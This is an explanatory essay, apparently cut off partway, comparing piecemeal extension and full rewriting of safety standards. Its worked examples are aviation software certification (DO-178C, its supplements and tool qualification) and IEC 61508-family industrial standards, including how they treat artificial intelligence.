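# Whether AI safety standards should be extended piecemeal or rewritten as technology changes

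## What are safety standards, and what counts as extending or rewriting one?

A safety standard is an agreed document stating what a developer must show before others accept a system as safe enough. Committees and regulators have written standards for aircraft software, factory controls, cars and many other technologies. They write for the technology of their day, and the standards usually stay in use long after that technology has changed. When something new arrives, such as software that learns its behaviour from data, the people in charge of a standard can add to the existing text or replace it.

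AI developers face the same choice with their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

An airliner's cabin-pressure controller illustrates the basic ideas behind safety standards. Airliners fly where the air is too thin to breathe safely, so the controller keeps the air inside denser than the air outside. Engineers express the pressure in the cabin as a "cabin pressure altitude", the height above sea level at which outdoor air would have the same pressure.

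### Laws, standards and means of compliance

In the United States, Congress gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the power to set minimum standards for aircraft design, which it does by writing binding regulations. One regulation, described in the FAA's *High Elevation Airport Operations* (2023), requires the cabin pressure altitude of large aircraft to stay at or below 8,000 feet in normal operation.

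That regulation contains no guidance on writing the controller's software. The FAA publishes such guidance in advisory circulars, which describe a means of compliance, a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a legal requirement is met. The circular on software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means". It is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. Most of the technical content is in DO-178C, a standard that a joint American and European committee wrote and that the FAA recognises in the circular.

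Europe has similar layers of rules, written by different bodies. According to a page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, the European Parliament and the Council adopt the basic law, the European Commission adopts the implementing rules, and EASA adopts the detailed specifications and the acceptable means of compliance. A company that follows EASA's means gets a "presumption of compliance", so national authorities have to treat it as obeying the law. A company that uses its own method has to prove that it complies. For airborne software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) adds that the alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety, and that EASA approves it product by product. A standard can therefore be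 legally voluntary even though nearly everyone has reason to follow it.

### From a hazard to the evidence

Manufacturers must provide more evidence when a failure would be more serious. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failures by their effects and sets a lower limit on how often the worse ones may happen.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
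|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

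The bottom row is very demanding. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours between them, a failure at that rate would be expected to occur 0.1 times over the fleet's life. In addition, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

Some cabin pressure failures belong in that row. The FAA's *Standards for Approval for High Altitude Operation of Subsonic Transport Airplanes* (1996) warns that more than two minutes at a cabin altitude above 25,000 feet without extra oxygen may cause permanent brain damage. Manufacturers must therefore show that any failure that would expose people to this is "extremely improbable", the regulatory term for the one-in-a-billion class.

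This arithmetic works poorly for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong inputs arrive. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, note that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. Complex systems also have too many possible states to test them all. Regulators instead grade the care that goes into development. They set an assurance level based on how bad a failure would be, and that level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The top level for aircraft software is Level A. Alaoui (2004), in a software vendor's catalogue, describes a cabin-pressure controller with Level A software from the German company Nord-Micro.

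The level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, and an activity is the work done to reach it. For the controller, one objective might be that the software requirements correctly reflect what the aircraft needs. The activity would be a review by engineers, and the evidence would be their record of what they checked and found. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for the most critical software.

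Requirements traceability links these pieces. The 8,000-foot limit leads to a requirement on the pressurisation system, which leads to a requirement on the software, then to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. Engineers follow the links down to look for requirements that nobody implemented, and back up to look for code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody intended.

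Verification looks for errors introduced during development, and how thorough it must be depends on the assurance level. Suppose the controller sounds a warning when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet and the aircraft is not using a high-altitude airport. These two yes-or-no conditions have four combinations. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and testing three of the four combinations is enough to show this. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can be enough. Hayhurst and colleagues' tutorial is about this one objective, which applies only to Level A software.

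### Three styles of rule

Some rules prescribe the technique or the equipment. EASA's *CS 25.841 Pressurised cabins* (2014) requires two pressure relief valves, which an inspector can check by counting them. Rushby traces this style to accident investigations, after which the authorities required practices that would prevent the same failure. He thinks it is effective when people apply it diligently, as with building codes. Its weakness is that it is based on past accidents, which matters more as new systems differ more from old ones.

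Other rules require an objective and leave the technique open. The same European text also sets the 8,000-foot limit without dictating how the controller should achieve it, and real rules often mix styles in this way. Rushby objects that lists of objectives are still based on experience with earlier systems. DO-178C allows alternative methods if developers explain why they satisfy the objectives, but it never explains why its own methods are sufficient, so developers have no reasoning to measure their own against.

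Under the most open style of standard, the developer supplies that reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". For the controller, the top claim might be that it will never expose passengers to a dangerous cabin altitude. The developer could argue this separately for the aircraft on the ground, in flight and in transition between the two, supporting each part with test results. This argument depends on the assumption that there are no other situations to consider, which a reviewer can see and challenge. However, Rushby finds no generally agreed way to judge how strong such an argument is, and he warns that reviewers are prone to confirmation bias.

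### The range of responses to new technology

The smallest response leaves the standard's text unchanged and deals with one product. US rules let the FAA write "special conditions" when a "novel or unusual design feature" leaves the existing standards inadequate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). For example, the standards for early jet airliners typically covered flight up to 41,000 or 42,000 feet. When manufacturers later wanted to fly small business jets as high as 51,000 feet, the FAA used special conditions to impose extra requirements. The FAA can also grant an exemption, or find that a design that doesn't literally comply with a rule makes up for it in other ways.

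A regulator can also change a number or a threshold. Before 2023, a manufacturer that wanted its aircraft to serve airports above 8,000 feet needed an individual finding from the FAA, and often an exemption too. The 2023 rule replaced these case-by-case approvals with general exceptions. Cabin altitude may now exceed 8,000 feet during take-off and landing at such airports, and designers may raise the altitude at which the warning sounds.

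A supplement is a separate document that adds, changes or deletes parts of a core standard to suit one technology. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, an explainer from a software tools company, lists three supplements, including one for code that tools generate from graphical models. A team generating a pressure controller's code from such models would use that supplement with the core standard, because the FAA does not accept a supplement by itself. If the team combined several such techniques, it would need several supplements and a plan stating which objectives from each document apply to each part of the software.

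A revision is a new edition that changes a standard's core text but keeps its structure and basic assumptions, while a rewrite replaces one or both. Despite its title, the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* proposed a rewrite for small aircraft. The proposal replaced prescriptive design requirements with performance-based ones, and categories based on weight and engine type with categories based on performance and risk. The FAA intended to keep the level of safety the same, so a rewrite need not be stricter or laxer than the standard it replaces.

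These responses form a range, and real cases often fall between two of them or move from one to another. DO-178C lightly revised the core text and added supplements. The treatment of business jets moved along the range over several decades. In 1996 the FAA wrote the special conditions it had been applying into the general regulation. It then granted exemptions from the new text, and later drafted general guidance based in part on those exemptions. Each step was small, but together they changed a good deal of what a manufacturer has to show. To judge whether a change is piecemeal, it is therefore better to ask whether the underlying assumptions have changed than to count the altered pages.

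### Three kinds of gap

New technology can leave a gap in a standard in three ways:

- No document covers the subject. The regulations did not address the unusual design features of jets flying above 40,000 feet, which is why the special conditions were necessary.
- An assumption is no longer true. Software standards grew up around code that people write, but a machine-learning system picks up its rules from data, and Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, concluded that this made most of the existing standards inapplicable.
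- Requirements that apply together conflict. At an airport above 8,000 feet the cabin has to match the outside pressure so that the crew can open the doors in an emergency, and the aircraft then breaks the 8,000-foot limit.

In the airport example, a rule conflicts with a practical necessity, but two documents can conflict in the same way. The repair likely to work depends on the kind of gap. A supplement is a natural fix for a missing subject. A false assumption is harder to fix with a supplement, because the assumption may run through the whole core text and the supplement would have to override every passage that depends on it. Conflicts between documents also become more likely as the documents multiply, so a long run of supplements can create new gaps.

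### Criteria for comparing the responses

Coverage is the share of real hazards that at least one document addresses. Coherence is whether a developer can satisfy all the applicable documents at once and tell which one prevails where they differ. Case-by-case approval can provide good coverage for a given product but poor coherence across an industry, because similar products may face different requirements.

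Speed here means how long it takes to get a usable rule after a technology arrives. General rules can be slow even when their content is settled. The FAA proposed its high-altitude rule in November 1989 and finished it in June 1996, although the text drew on conditions it had been using for many years. The high-airport rule took from April 2019 to June 2023. In both cases, manufacturers could proceed in the meantime through individual approvals, which is the main advantage of having a small response available.

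Individual approvals require new work each time. For each high-airport design, the FAA had to evaluate the request, analyse the design and write a memorandum, and the manufacturer had to do its own paperwork. A general rule takes more work to write but removes that burden from every later project. Rewrites also require retraining people and rebuilding processes that worked.

Continuity of evidence is whether proof gathered under the old rules still counts under the new ones. The FAA's software circular largely protects it. A company with sound processes under the previous edition, DO-178B, may keep using them for new software if it meets certain conditions. If older software is used unmodified in a new installation, its original approval can still stand, provided it has a clean service history and a high enough software level.

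The last criterion is resistance to weakening, meaning how hard it is for the people under a rule to get it loosened without a good safety reason. Before the FAA issued its 1996 rule, several commenters asked it to drop a higher structural safety factor for aircraft flying above 45,000 feet. The FAA refused, because a rapid loss of pressure at that height could be catastrophic. But it withdrew, pending further study, a proposal that pilots breathe pure oxygen when a pressure failure could expose them to cabin altitudes above 34,000 feet. That may have been reasonable, and outsiders can judge it because the FAA published the original proposal and its answers to the objections.

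## How did aviation extend its software standard, and what gaps remained?

DO-178C is the fourth edition of a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish jointly. Each document has an American number and a European one, so DO-178C is also ED-12C. Regulators treat the two texts as equivalent.

| Edition | Year | Software levels, from most to least critical |
|---|---|---|
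| DO-178 | 1982 | Critical, Essential, Non-Essential |
| DO-178A | 1985 | 1, 2, 3 |
| DO-178B | 1992 | A, B, C, D |
| DO-178C | 2011 | A, B, C, D |

Histories usually date the first edition to 1982, although RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. The old editions still matter because aircraft and their software stay in service for decades. The FAA's software circular has a conversion table for companies that want to reuse old programs. Software that met Level 2 under DO-178A, for example, is acceptable today for Levels B, C and D but not for Level A.

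The next committee tried to preserve the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which had 66 objectives written to be independent of any particular programming language or tool. Over the following decade users raised many questions about it, and RTCA and EUROCAE answered some of them in a companion document, DO-248B, which could clarify the standard but not add guidance. Regulators dealt with other problems through their own position papers, internal orders and project-by-project review items, so developers could no longer rely on the standard alone to learn everything that the authorities expected.

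### The 2004 mandate

In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to update the standard. Its terms of reference, reproduced in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), list 14 tasks. The committee was to modify DO-178B, write guidance for specific technologies, document the reason for each existing objective, and work through a spreadsheet of known issues. It also had to combine the regulators' scattered papers into one agreed text. Companies had asked for clearer rules on models, mathematical proof, software tools and off-the-shelf software.

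DO-178B seemed to strike a good balance between the effort compliance took and the confidence it gave, so the committee aimed to revise it "without raising the bar". Members could still add requirements, but each change had to meet a documented need, and they had to consider its economic impact without compromising safety.

An early directive required the committee to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text", including the objectives, activities, software levels and structure. After many procedural discussions, the committee reworded it. Members were now to make whatever changes were needed to cover current practice and emerging trends, and to let the standard change with technology, while "maintaining backward compatibility with DO-178B". In Pothon's view, the new wording was closer to the original intent. It protected companies already complying with the standard rather than the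 text itself.

Other directives still discouraged changes to the core. For each proposed change, members had to check whether a supporting document could address the issue instead. They also needed a documented reason to change the number of software levels or the link between levels and hazards.

The core text of DO-178C is close to that of DO-178B. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) rates each change by its effect on the FAA engineers who review applications. Most of the changes are rated "moderate", meaning the engineers have to make some new checks but the basic concepts are the same. The number of objectives rose from 66 to 71, but DO-178B's text had already required the work behind three of the five additions. That work had been left out of the summary tables or listed in the wrong place.

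The other two cover a subject that DO-178B omitted. Manufacturers often store settings in a separate file so that one program can serve several versions of an aircraft. Changing the file can change the aircraft's behaviour without any change to the program. DO-178C calls these settings "parameter data items" and requires developers to verify the file and ensure that the verification is complete. Regulators had previously handled such files case by case.

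### How a supplement works

The committee wrote supplements for new techniques, because adding every technique to the core would have made it long and tied it to the technology of the day. It hoped later committees could add more supplements without changing the core or the existing ones.

Each supplement uses the same section numbers as the core. For every section, it either states that the core text is unchanged or replaces it with a version for the new technique. New subsections go at the end and carry a prefix. For example, MB.6.8.1 is a subsection that the model-based supplement adds to section 6, on verification. Developers who use a technique that has a supplement should apply it, reading it side by side with the core. AdaCore calls these documents "overriding supplements" because they have the same standing as the core and their text replaces the core's wherever the two differ.

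According to DO-248C, the updated companion document, the official reason for this arrangement is that developers using newer techniques could not always tell how the core objectives corresponded to their own terms and methods (quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1053 Use of Supplements Clarifications*, 2020). Much of a supplement therefore translates the core objectives into those terms and methods, although each supplement also adds or changes some requirements.

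In Europe, the supplement DO-331 is numbered ED-218, DO-332 is ED-217 and DO-333 is ED-216. Pothon swaps the numbers for DO-331 and DO-333, but the FAA and EASA circulars, the forum and AdaCore all list them correctly.

### Model-based development (DO-331)

In model-based development, engineers describe the software's behaviour in a model, usually a diagram of connected blocks, and often use a tool to turn it into code. The core standard assumes that engineers write high-level requirements stating what the software must do, then separate low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then the code. They check each step against the one before. A model can replace the high-level requirements, the low-level ones or both, and it may then be unclear what to check the model against.

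Companies were using models in safety-critical aircraft software before DO-178B was published in 1992, but the standard had no special guidance on them. DO-248C acknowledges that people had applied the objectives inconsistently to models, simulation and automatic code generation.

DO-331 explains how different kinds of model relate to the levels of requirements. It also adds many objectives that let developers replace some of the usual reviews and tests with simulation, in which they run the model on prepared cases. Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development* (2012), an article by employees of two avionics software suppliers, describes the hardest argument over this supplement. On some earlier projects, engineers had tested only the model and not the final program on the aircraft's computer. The committee decided that developers must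 still verify the final program independently on that computer. This matters because a code generator or compiler can introduce an error that is not in the model.

The boundary between simulation and other checks was still unclear, so the FAA addressed it again in a 2017 circular. Under the circular, developers identify each review or analysis objective they plan to meet by simulation and justify in detail how the simulation fully meets it. They have to meet the rest by ordinary reviews and analyses.

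### Object-oriented technology (DO-332)

Object-oriented programs group data and operations into classes, and a programmer can build a new class by inheriting from an old one and overriding parts of it. A program might have a general "altimeter" class, with subclasses for pressure and radar altimeters. The line "read altitude" may then run either subclass's version, and the computer selects which one while the program is running. The core's objectives on traceability and test coverage are easiest to meet when an engineer can tell from a line of code what will run, and inheritance makes that harder.

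One of the two verification objectives that DO-332 adds is local type consistency, which requires a subclass to behave as the rest of the program expects its parent class to behave. If the program expects altitude in feet and one of two subclasses returns it in metres, both could pass their own tests and the aircraft would still get a wrong altitude.

The other objective concerns dynamic memory management. A program that reserves all its memory at the start is fairly predictable, but object-oriented programs often request and release memory as they run. Developers have to show that the program will not exhaust its memory, release memory it still needs, break the free space into unusably small pieces, or take unlimited time to find space.

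The supplement also covers related techniques, such as type conversion, that are common outside object-oriented programming. Military Embedded Systems points out that it could therefore apply to most projects, including many whose developers would not call them object-oriented.

### Formal methods (DO-333)

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. A test checks one set of inputs at a time, while a proof can cover every possible input. The core standard relies mainly on tests and human review. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and DO-248C notes that the industry hesitated to adopt them despite growing evidence of their benefits.

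DO-333 sets out when a proof can count as evidence. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports something as true when it might be false. Developers may then use proofs for all or part of a verification step.

Developers who use proofs still have to test, because a proof about the source code does not show that the compiler translated it correctly or that the program works on the aircraft's computer. The committee therefore kept the core standard's objectives for verifying the final program, as it had for models.

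### Why tool qualification became a separate document (DO-330)

Developers use tools to write and check code. If nobody verifies a tool's output, a faulty tool can introduce a fault into the aircraft or miss one that is already there. In that case, the developers have to qualify the tool by showing that it is at least as reliable as the work it replaces.

DO-178B divided these tools into "development tools", which could insert an error, and "verification tools", which could only miss one. Development tools had to meet the same objectives as the airborne software, while verification tools were much easier to qualify. The objectives for airborne software often made little sense for a tool. For example, a program that runs out of stack memory in flight may endanger the aircraft, but a code generator that does so on the ground just stops running.

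DO-178C replaces the two groups with three criteria, which combine with the software level to give one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5 (lightest). The new criterion covers a checking tool whose results the team also uses to justify skipping another check. For Level A and B software, such a tool needs TQL-4 instead of TQL-5, because the team has removed one of several checks that might have caught an error.

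The detailed requirements went into DO-330, a standalone document rather than a supplement. The committee wanted it to be usable outside aviation, including by makers of cars, spacecraft and medical devices, so that a tool vendor could qualify a product for several industries through one process. DO-178C still determines when a tool needs qualification and at what level.

### One project under five documents

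All five documents would apply to a Level A flight-control program if engineers modeled its control laws, a tool generated object-oriented code from the model, and analysts proved that the program never commands the elevators beyond a safe angle.

| Part of the project | Document | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | DO-178C | That it meets every Level A objective, as changed by the supplements |
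| The model and its simulations | DO-331 | What each model represents, and why simulation satisfies each objective claimed for it |
| The generated classes | DO-332 | That subclasses behave consistently and memory management is robust |
| The proof about the elevators | DO-333 | That the notation is exact and the analysis sound |
| The code generator and proof tool | DO-330 | That each tool is reliable enough for the checks it replaces |

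The supplements on models and proofs overlap here. If the modelling notation has an exact mathematical meaning, the control-law model is also a formal model, so the team could try to meet the same objective by simulation under DO-331 or by proof under DO-333. Military Embedded Systems reported in 2012 that neither supplement had definitively settled this overlap, and expected the FAA to address it in circulars. Under the FAA's current circular, each team has to resolve the overlap in its certification plan and get the FAA to agree.

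The team would also find that DO-332 and the core standard, which developers have to use together, assign different software levels to some memory-management activities. RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* lists a paper on this discrepancy among the clarification papers that the user forum has published.

The tools add further requirements. If nobody verifies the code that the generator produces, the generator needs TQL-1, the strictest level. If the vendor wrote the generator in an object-oriented language, its qualification plan must also account for DO-332. The proof tool might need only TQL-5 if the team uses it for a single check, but it would need TQL-4 if the team also uses the proof to justify dropping other checks.

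The forum advises developers who find this daunting to avoid the features that need the most justification. The team could, for example, forbid a class to inherit from several parents and use the proof alongside tests rather than in place of them. It would then have less to explain, but would also gain less from the new techniques. Whatever the team chooses, it still has to test the final program on the aircraft's computer, which gives some protection if it has misjudged how the supplements fit together.

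### Faults that the revision left or created

Pothon documents several faults that remain in the published text. The phrase "compiling, linking and loading data" sometimes means the instructions that engineers give to their tools and sometimes the results. One section lists it as both an input and an output of the same process. This fault is probably minor. Pothon still considers the text understandable and advises developers to make the distinction in their own plans.

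The gap in timing is more serious. Flight software must finish its calculations on time, so developers have to establish its worst-case execution time. DO-178B put this under reviews and analysis of the source code. That was reasonable when programmers wrote in assembly language, where each instruction corresponds closely to what the processor does, but with modern compilers and processors, engineers often need to run the program to measure it. The committee considered moving the subject to testing but agreed not to change the approach significantly. It added one sentence about the effects of compilers and hardware and another noting that reviews and analysis may not be enough, but the structure of the standard still reflects the false assumption that they are.

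The revision also created an inconsistency at Level D. To make off-the-shelf software easier to use, the committee stopped requiring developers to supply source code as evidence at that level. But Level D developers still have to archive what they would need to regenerate the software, which is hard to do without the source code. The committee explained in DO-248C that the code must exist even though developers need not submit it. Pothon expected that more clarification would be needed.

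The committee had also planned to write down the reason for each objective early on, which would have helped settle some of the arguments about the core text. The work came too late for that, so the committee had to decide which objectives to keep or change without these explanations. They appeared in DO-248C with the finished package. They may help readers, and they partly answer Rushby's objection that the standard does not explain why its own methods are sufficient.

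The newly written documents also had faults. Of the 26 clarification papers on the forum's list, ten concern DO-330 alone, compared with two for DO-331 and one for DO-332. One of the DO-330 papers describes an inconsistency between two sets of objectives for TQL-5 tools, and a paper on DO-333 deals with references missing from its tables. The counts measure questions rather than danger, and DO-330 may attract more questions because several industries can use it. Even so, the counts suggest that writing a new text from scratch creates problems that revising a familiar one does not.

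### Subjects handled in other documents

Air traffic control and other ground systems have their own software standard, DO-278, which borrows heavily from DO-178. The committee originally wanted to merge the two, with the ground-specific material in a separate section or a supplement. RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the idea, partly because some companies feared side effects on projects already using DO-278. The committee instead revised DO-278 separately as DO-278A, so the two standards have to be kept consistent. One of the forum's papers is about differences between their objectives for configuration data.

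Multicore processors were already common in office computers when DO-178C appeared, but neither its core document nor any supplement gives specific guidance on them. These processors run several programs at once on different cores, which share memory and other resources. One program can therefore slow down another, and timing results measured while a program runs alone may no longer hold. A joint team of certification authorities published a position paper on the problem in 2014 and revised it in 2016. EASA turned this into formal guidance in 2022 and the FAA did so in 2024, more than twelve years after DO-178C. Until then, regulators had to handle multicore designs project by project.

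Security is also covered by separate standards, including DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, which a different committee writes. DO-178C is mainly about preventing mistakes, whereas security engineers have to assume that someone is trying to cause a failure. The committee's terms of reference, RTCA (2026), include revising DO-355A to address gaps that its users have reported. The committee's minutes in RTCA (2025) record that EASA was revising its own security guidance to recognise the newer standards, with no planned release date.

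Dividing a subject among committees can leave no one responsible for parts of it. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records a discussion of jamming (blocking the radio signals that aircraft use) and spoofing (faking them). The leaders of the radio-spectrum committee thought the security committee should handle the issue. The security committee's leaders replied that a government advisory group was looking at spoofing but not at jamming. The chairman noted that many committees were considering the issue but that RTCA had nothing overarching on it, and the Program Management Committee set up a group to decide who should handle it.

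The gap in guidance on off-the-shelf and open-source software has lasted the longest. Companies asked for better guidance on it when the revision began in 2004. DO-178C relaxed the Level D requirements and expanded its advice on service history, the use of a program's past record as evidence. Drone developers still had difficulties with the standard, which led to a new joint committee. RTCA expected the committee to finish its work by the third quarter of 2021.

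RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) split the resulting supplement into two releases so that part of it could appear sooner. The first covers Levels C and D, and the second adds the more critical Levels A and B. The committee had not agreed on some aspects of service history, so it planned a report on what it would need to reach agreement. EUROCAE put a draft of the first release out for comment in February 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-337* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*, the working group's page, lists both releases as drafts, with target dates of June 2026 and June 2027. At RTCA's December 2025 meeting, the FAA's representative would not commit to accepting the supplement for Levels A and B because the agency wanted to see the final document and how companies used it.

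Machine learning did not get a DO-178C supplement at all, and a separate committee has been writing a standard for it, ED-324.

### Practitioners' complaints and the case for the supplements

Some criticisms of DO-178C rest on people's impressions. Adams (2012), in *DO-178C*, a column in an aviation magazine, reported that some participants thought software tool vendors had too much influence, especially over the model-based supplement. One said the FAA had exercised little control. The vendors did have a commercial interest in which tools would earn credit, and FAA officials told Adams they knew about the concerns over that supplement. But the column does not name the participants or identify any requirement that the committee weakened for a vendor's benefit. On the disputed question of testing the final program, the committee took the stricter position. An industry trainer quoted in the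 column said the package had many more positives than negatives.

Complaints about delay and length are easier to confirm. According to Adams, the committee finished three years late and produced about 700 pages. Daniels, Tudor and Hannan (2014) report in *DO-178C* that the effort took six years.

Drone developers complained that the supplements were a burden. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied in 2020 that developers should see the supplements as a way to get credit for modern techniques, and that they could tailor their work to the safety risk. That reply is reasonable for a company that wants to use formal proofs, but it does little for a small company that finds the core standard too heavy. EUROCAE has since begun to provide for such companies with a separate standard. Its *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) presents a draft software standard for drones, light aircraft and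 other lower-risk uses, which sets minimum requirements and prescribes few detailed methods.

The main argument for the supplements is that they covered new techniques without disrupting a core standard that worked. Companies could keep sound DO-178B processes, and the software levels kept their meaning. The revision also let EASA cut older guidance from its own software memorandum. EASA removed the section on object-oriented techniques because DO-332 now covered the subject, and it dropped other sections that DO-178C and DO-248C had made unnecessary.

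It is harder to show that extending the standard kept aircraft safer than a rewrite would have, since nobody tried both. The accident record is also a poor test of the software standard alone, because DO-178C begins with the requirements that systems engineers give the software team. Following it would not necessarily expose a dangerous requirement, such as those behind the 737 MAX crashes. Researchers working with the FAA later tried a more radical alternative, Overarching Properties, which would replace the long lists of objectives with a few general ones.

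RTCA and EUROCAE still make changes piecemeal. Under the 2024 terms of reference, new documents should not force changes on projects that are finished or under way. In December 2025 the joint software committee submitted a list of documents to update, which EUROCAE published as *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025). RTCA's minutes name three documents, DO-330, DO-331 and DO-248C, but not the core text of DO-178C, which was then 14 years old.

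## How did industrial and automotive safety standards absorb new software?

Unlike airliners, which share a single software standard, factories, railways and cars follow several. Many of their rules descend from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010, and committees in several industries have written their own versions of it.

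IEC 61508 was itself a response to new technology. Engineers used to build the automatic shutdown systems of industrial plants from electromechanical relays, until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, reports that engineers objected that software was harder to inspect than wiring and too easy to change. Its faults could also stay hidden for long periods until an unusual condition triggered them, and there was no agreed way to develop software for safety-critical uses. People now object to machine learning on similar grounds.

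### The safety life cycle

A chemical reactor can burst if the pressure inside gets too high. The plant's ordinary controls keep the pressure normal, and a separate safety function shuts the reactor down if those controls fail. IEC 61508 divides the life of such a safety system into 16 phases. In the first five, engineers define the equipment, work out what could go wrong, and decide which safety functions it needs and how reliable each one must be. They then plan the later work, build the safety system, install it and validate it on site. The remaining phases cover operation, modification and decommissioning.

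During the operating phase, which can last 30 years or more, staff record failures and recalculate the system's reliability. If reliability is below the required level, they test the equipment more often or replace it. Anyone who modifies the system has to return to the appropriate earlier phase and work forward from there. Retraining a machine learning model modifies the system, so this rule applies to it.

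### Integrity levels and tables of techniques

Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts less than once a year on average, the level limits the chance that the function fails when needed. For one that acts more often or works continuously, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
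|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

If the reactor's pressure rises dangerously about once a year and the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 200 years, the shutdown function may fail at most once in 200 demands. That is a probability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2. Some industries avoid SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but railways rely on it. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking that keeps trains apart is SIL 4 and the control of the train doors is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

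For software, as in aviation, the level mainly determines how much care the developers must take. IEC 61508 sets this out in tables that rate each technique at every level as "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended", or make no recommendation either way. For example, the tables highly recommend automated checks for error-prone programming features at SIL 3 and 4 but make no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. Developers choose techniques from the tables and justify their choices. The CASS (2023) template has assessors look for a mathematically exact specification of the safety function at SIL 4.

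The tables are more prescriptive than DO-178C's objectives, and they reflect the software in use when they were written. The IEC can add to them between editions. In August 2024, for example, it added a specification on mathematical and logical techniques, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024).

### Versions for each industry

The IEC meant IEC 61508 to serve both as a model for other committees and as a fallback for industries without their own standard. The process industry uses IEC 61511, nuclear power uses IEC 61513, and European railways use a family of standards that includes EN 50126. Machine builders can use IEC 62061, and carmakers use ISO 26262. Some of these cover only part of what IEC 61508 covers. Process plants, for example, mostly buy controllers that the manufacturer has already certified under IEC 61508, and follow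 IEC 61511 when combining and operating them.

Basing each industry's standard on a parent standard lets the industry use familiar terms and examples. It also spreads any weakness in the parent standard, since a committee that copies its tables also adopts the assumptions behind them.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in the fifth row of its table of techniques for designing a program's architecture. Braband and Schäbe (2020) report in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the table rates this technique "not recommended" at safety integrity levels (SIL) 2, 3 and 4. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) add in *AI at work* that the table is neutral at SIL 1.

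Some authors read this row as a general ban on AI. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) write that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and that the standards for trains, machinery and process plants are just as rigid. Lundteigen also teaches that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

The row, however, covers only systems that use AI to correct their own faults. Braband and Schäbe, who work for a railway manufacturer and a certification company, point out that AI in the control system itself would be a feature, not a reaction to a fault. The row therefore does not cover a neural network that stops a robot arm when someone comes near.

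Part 7 of the standard explains the row in surprisingly favourable terms, describing AI as an efficient aid to predicting and correcting faults because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". This description fits the rule-based AI of earlier decades, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no such rules to compare with the specification.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a supplier's help page about the equivalent hardware tables, says that developers must give reasons for departing from a rating.

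Even so, developers who read the fifth row correctly are not much better off, and deleting it would change very little. They still have to show that the software meets a correct specification, behaves predictably and has a design people can understand. Lundteigen bases much of her reading on these requirements, and she is right that all of them are hard to meet with a trained network. The 2010 edition gives no method for doing so. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by KAN, Germany's occupational safety standards commission, concluded that the standard contains no usable information on AI.

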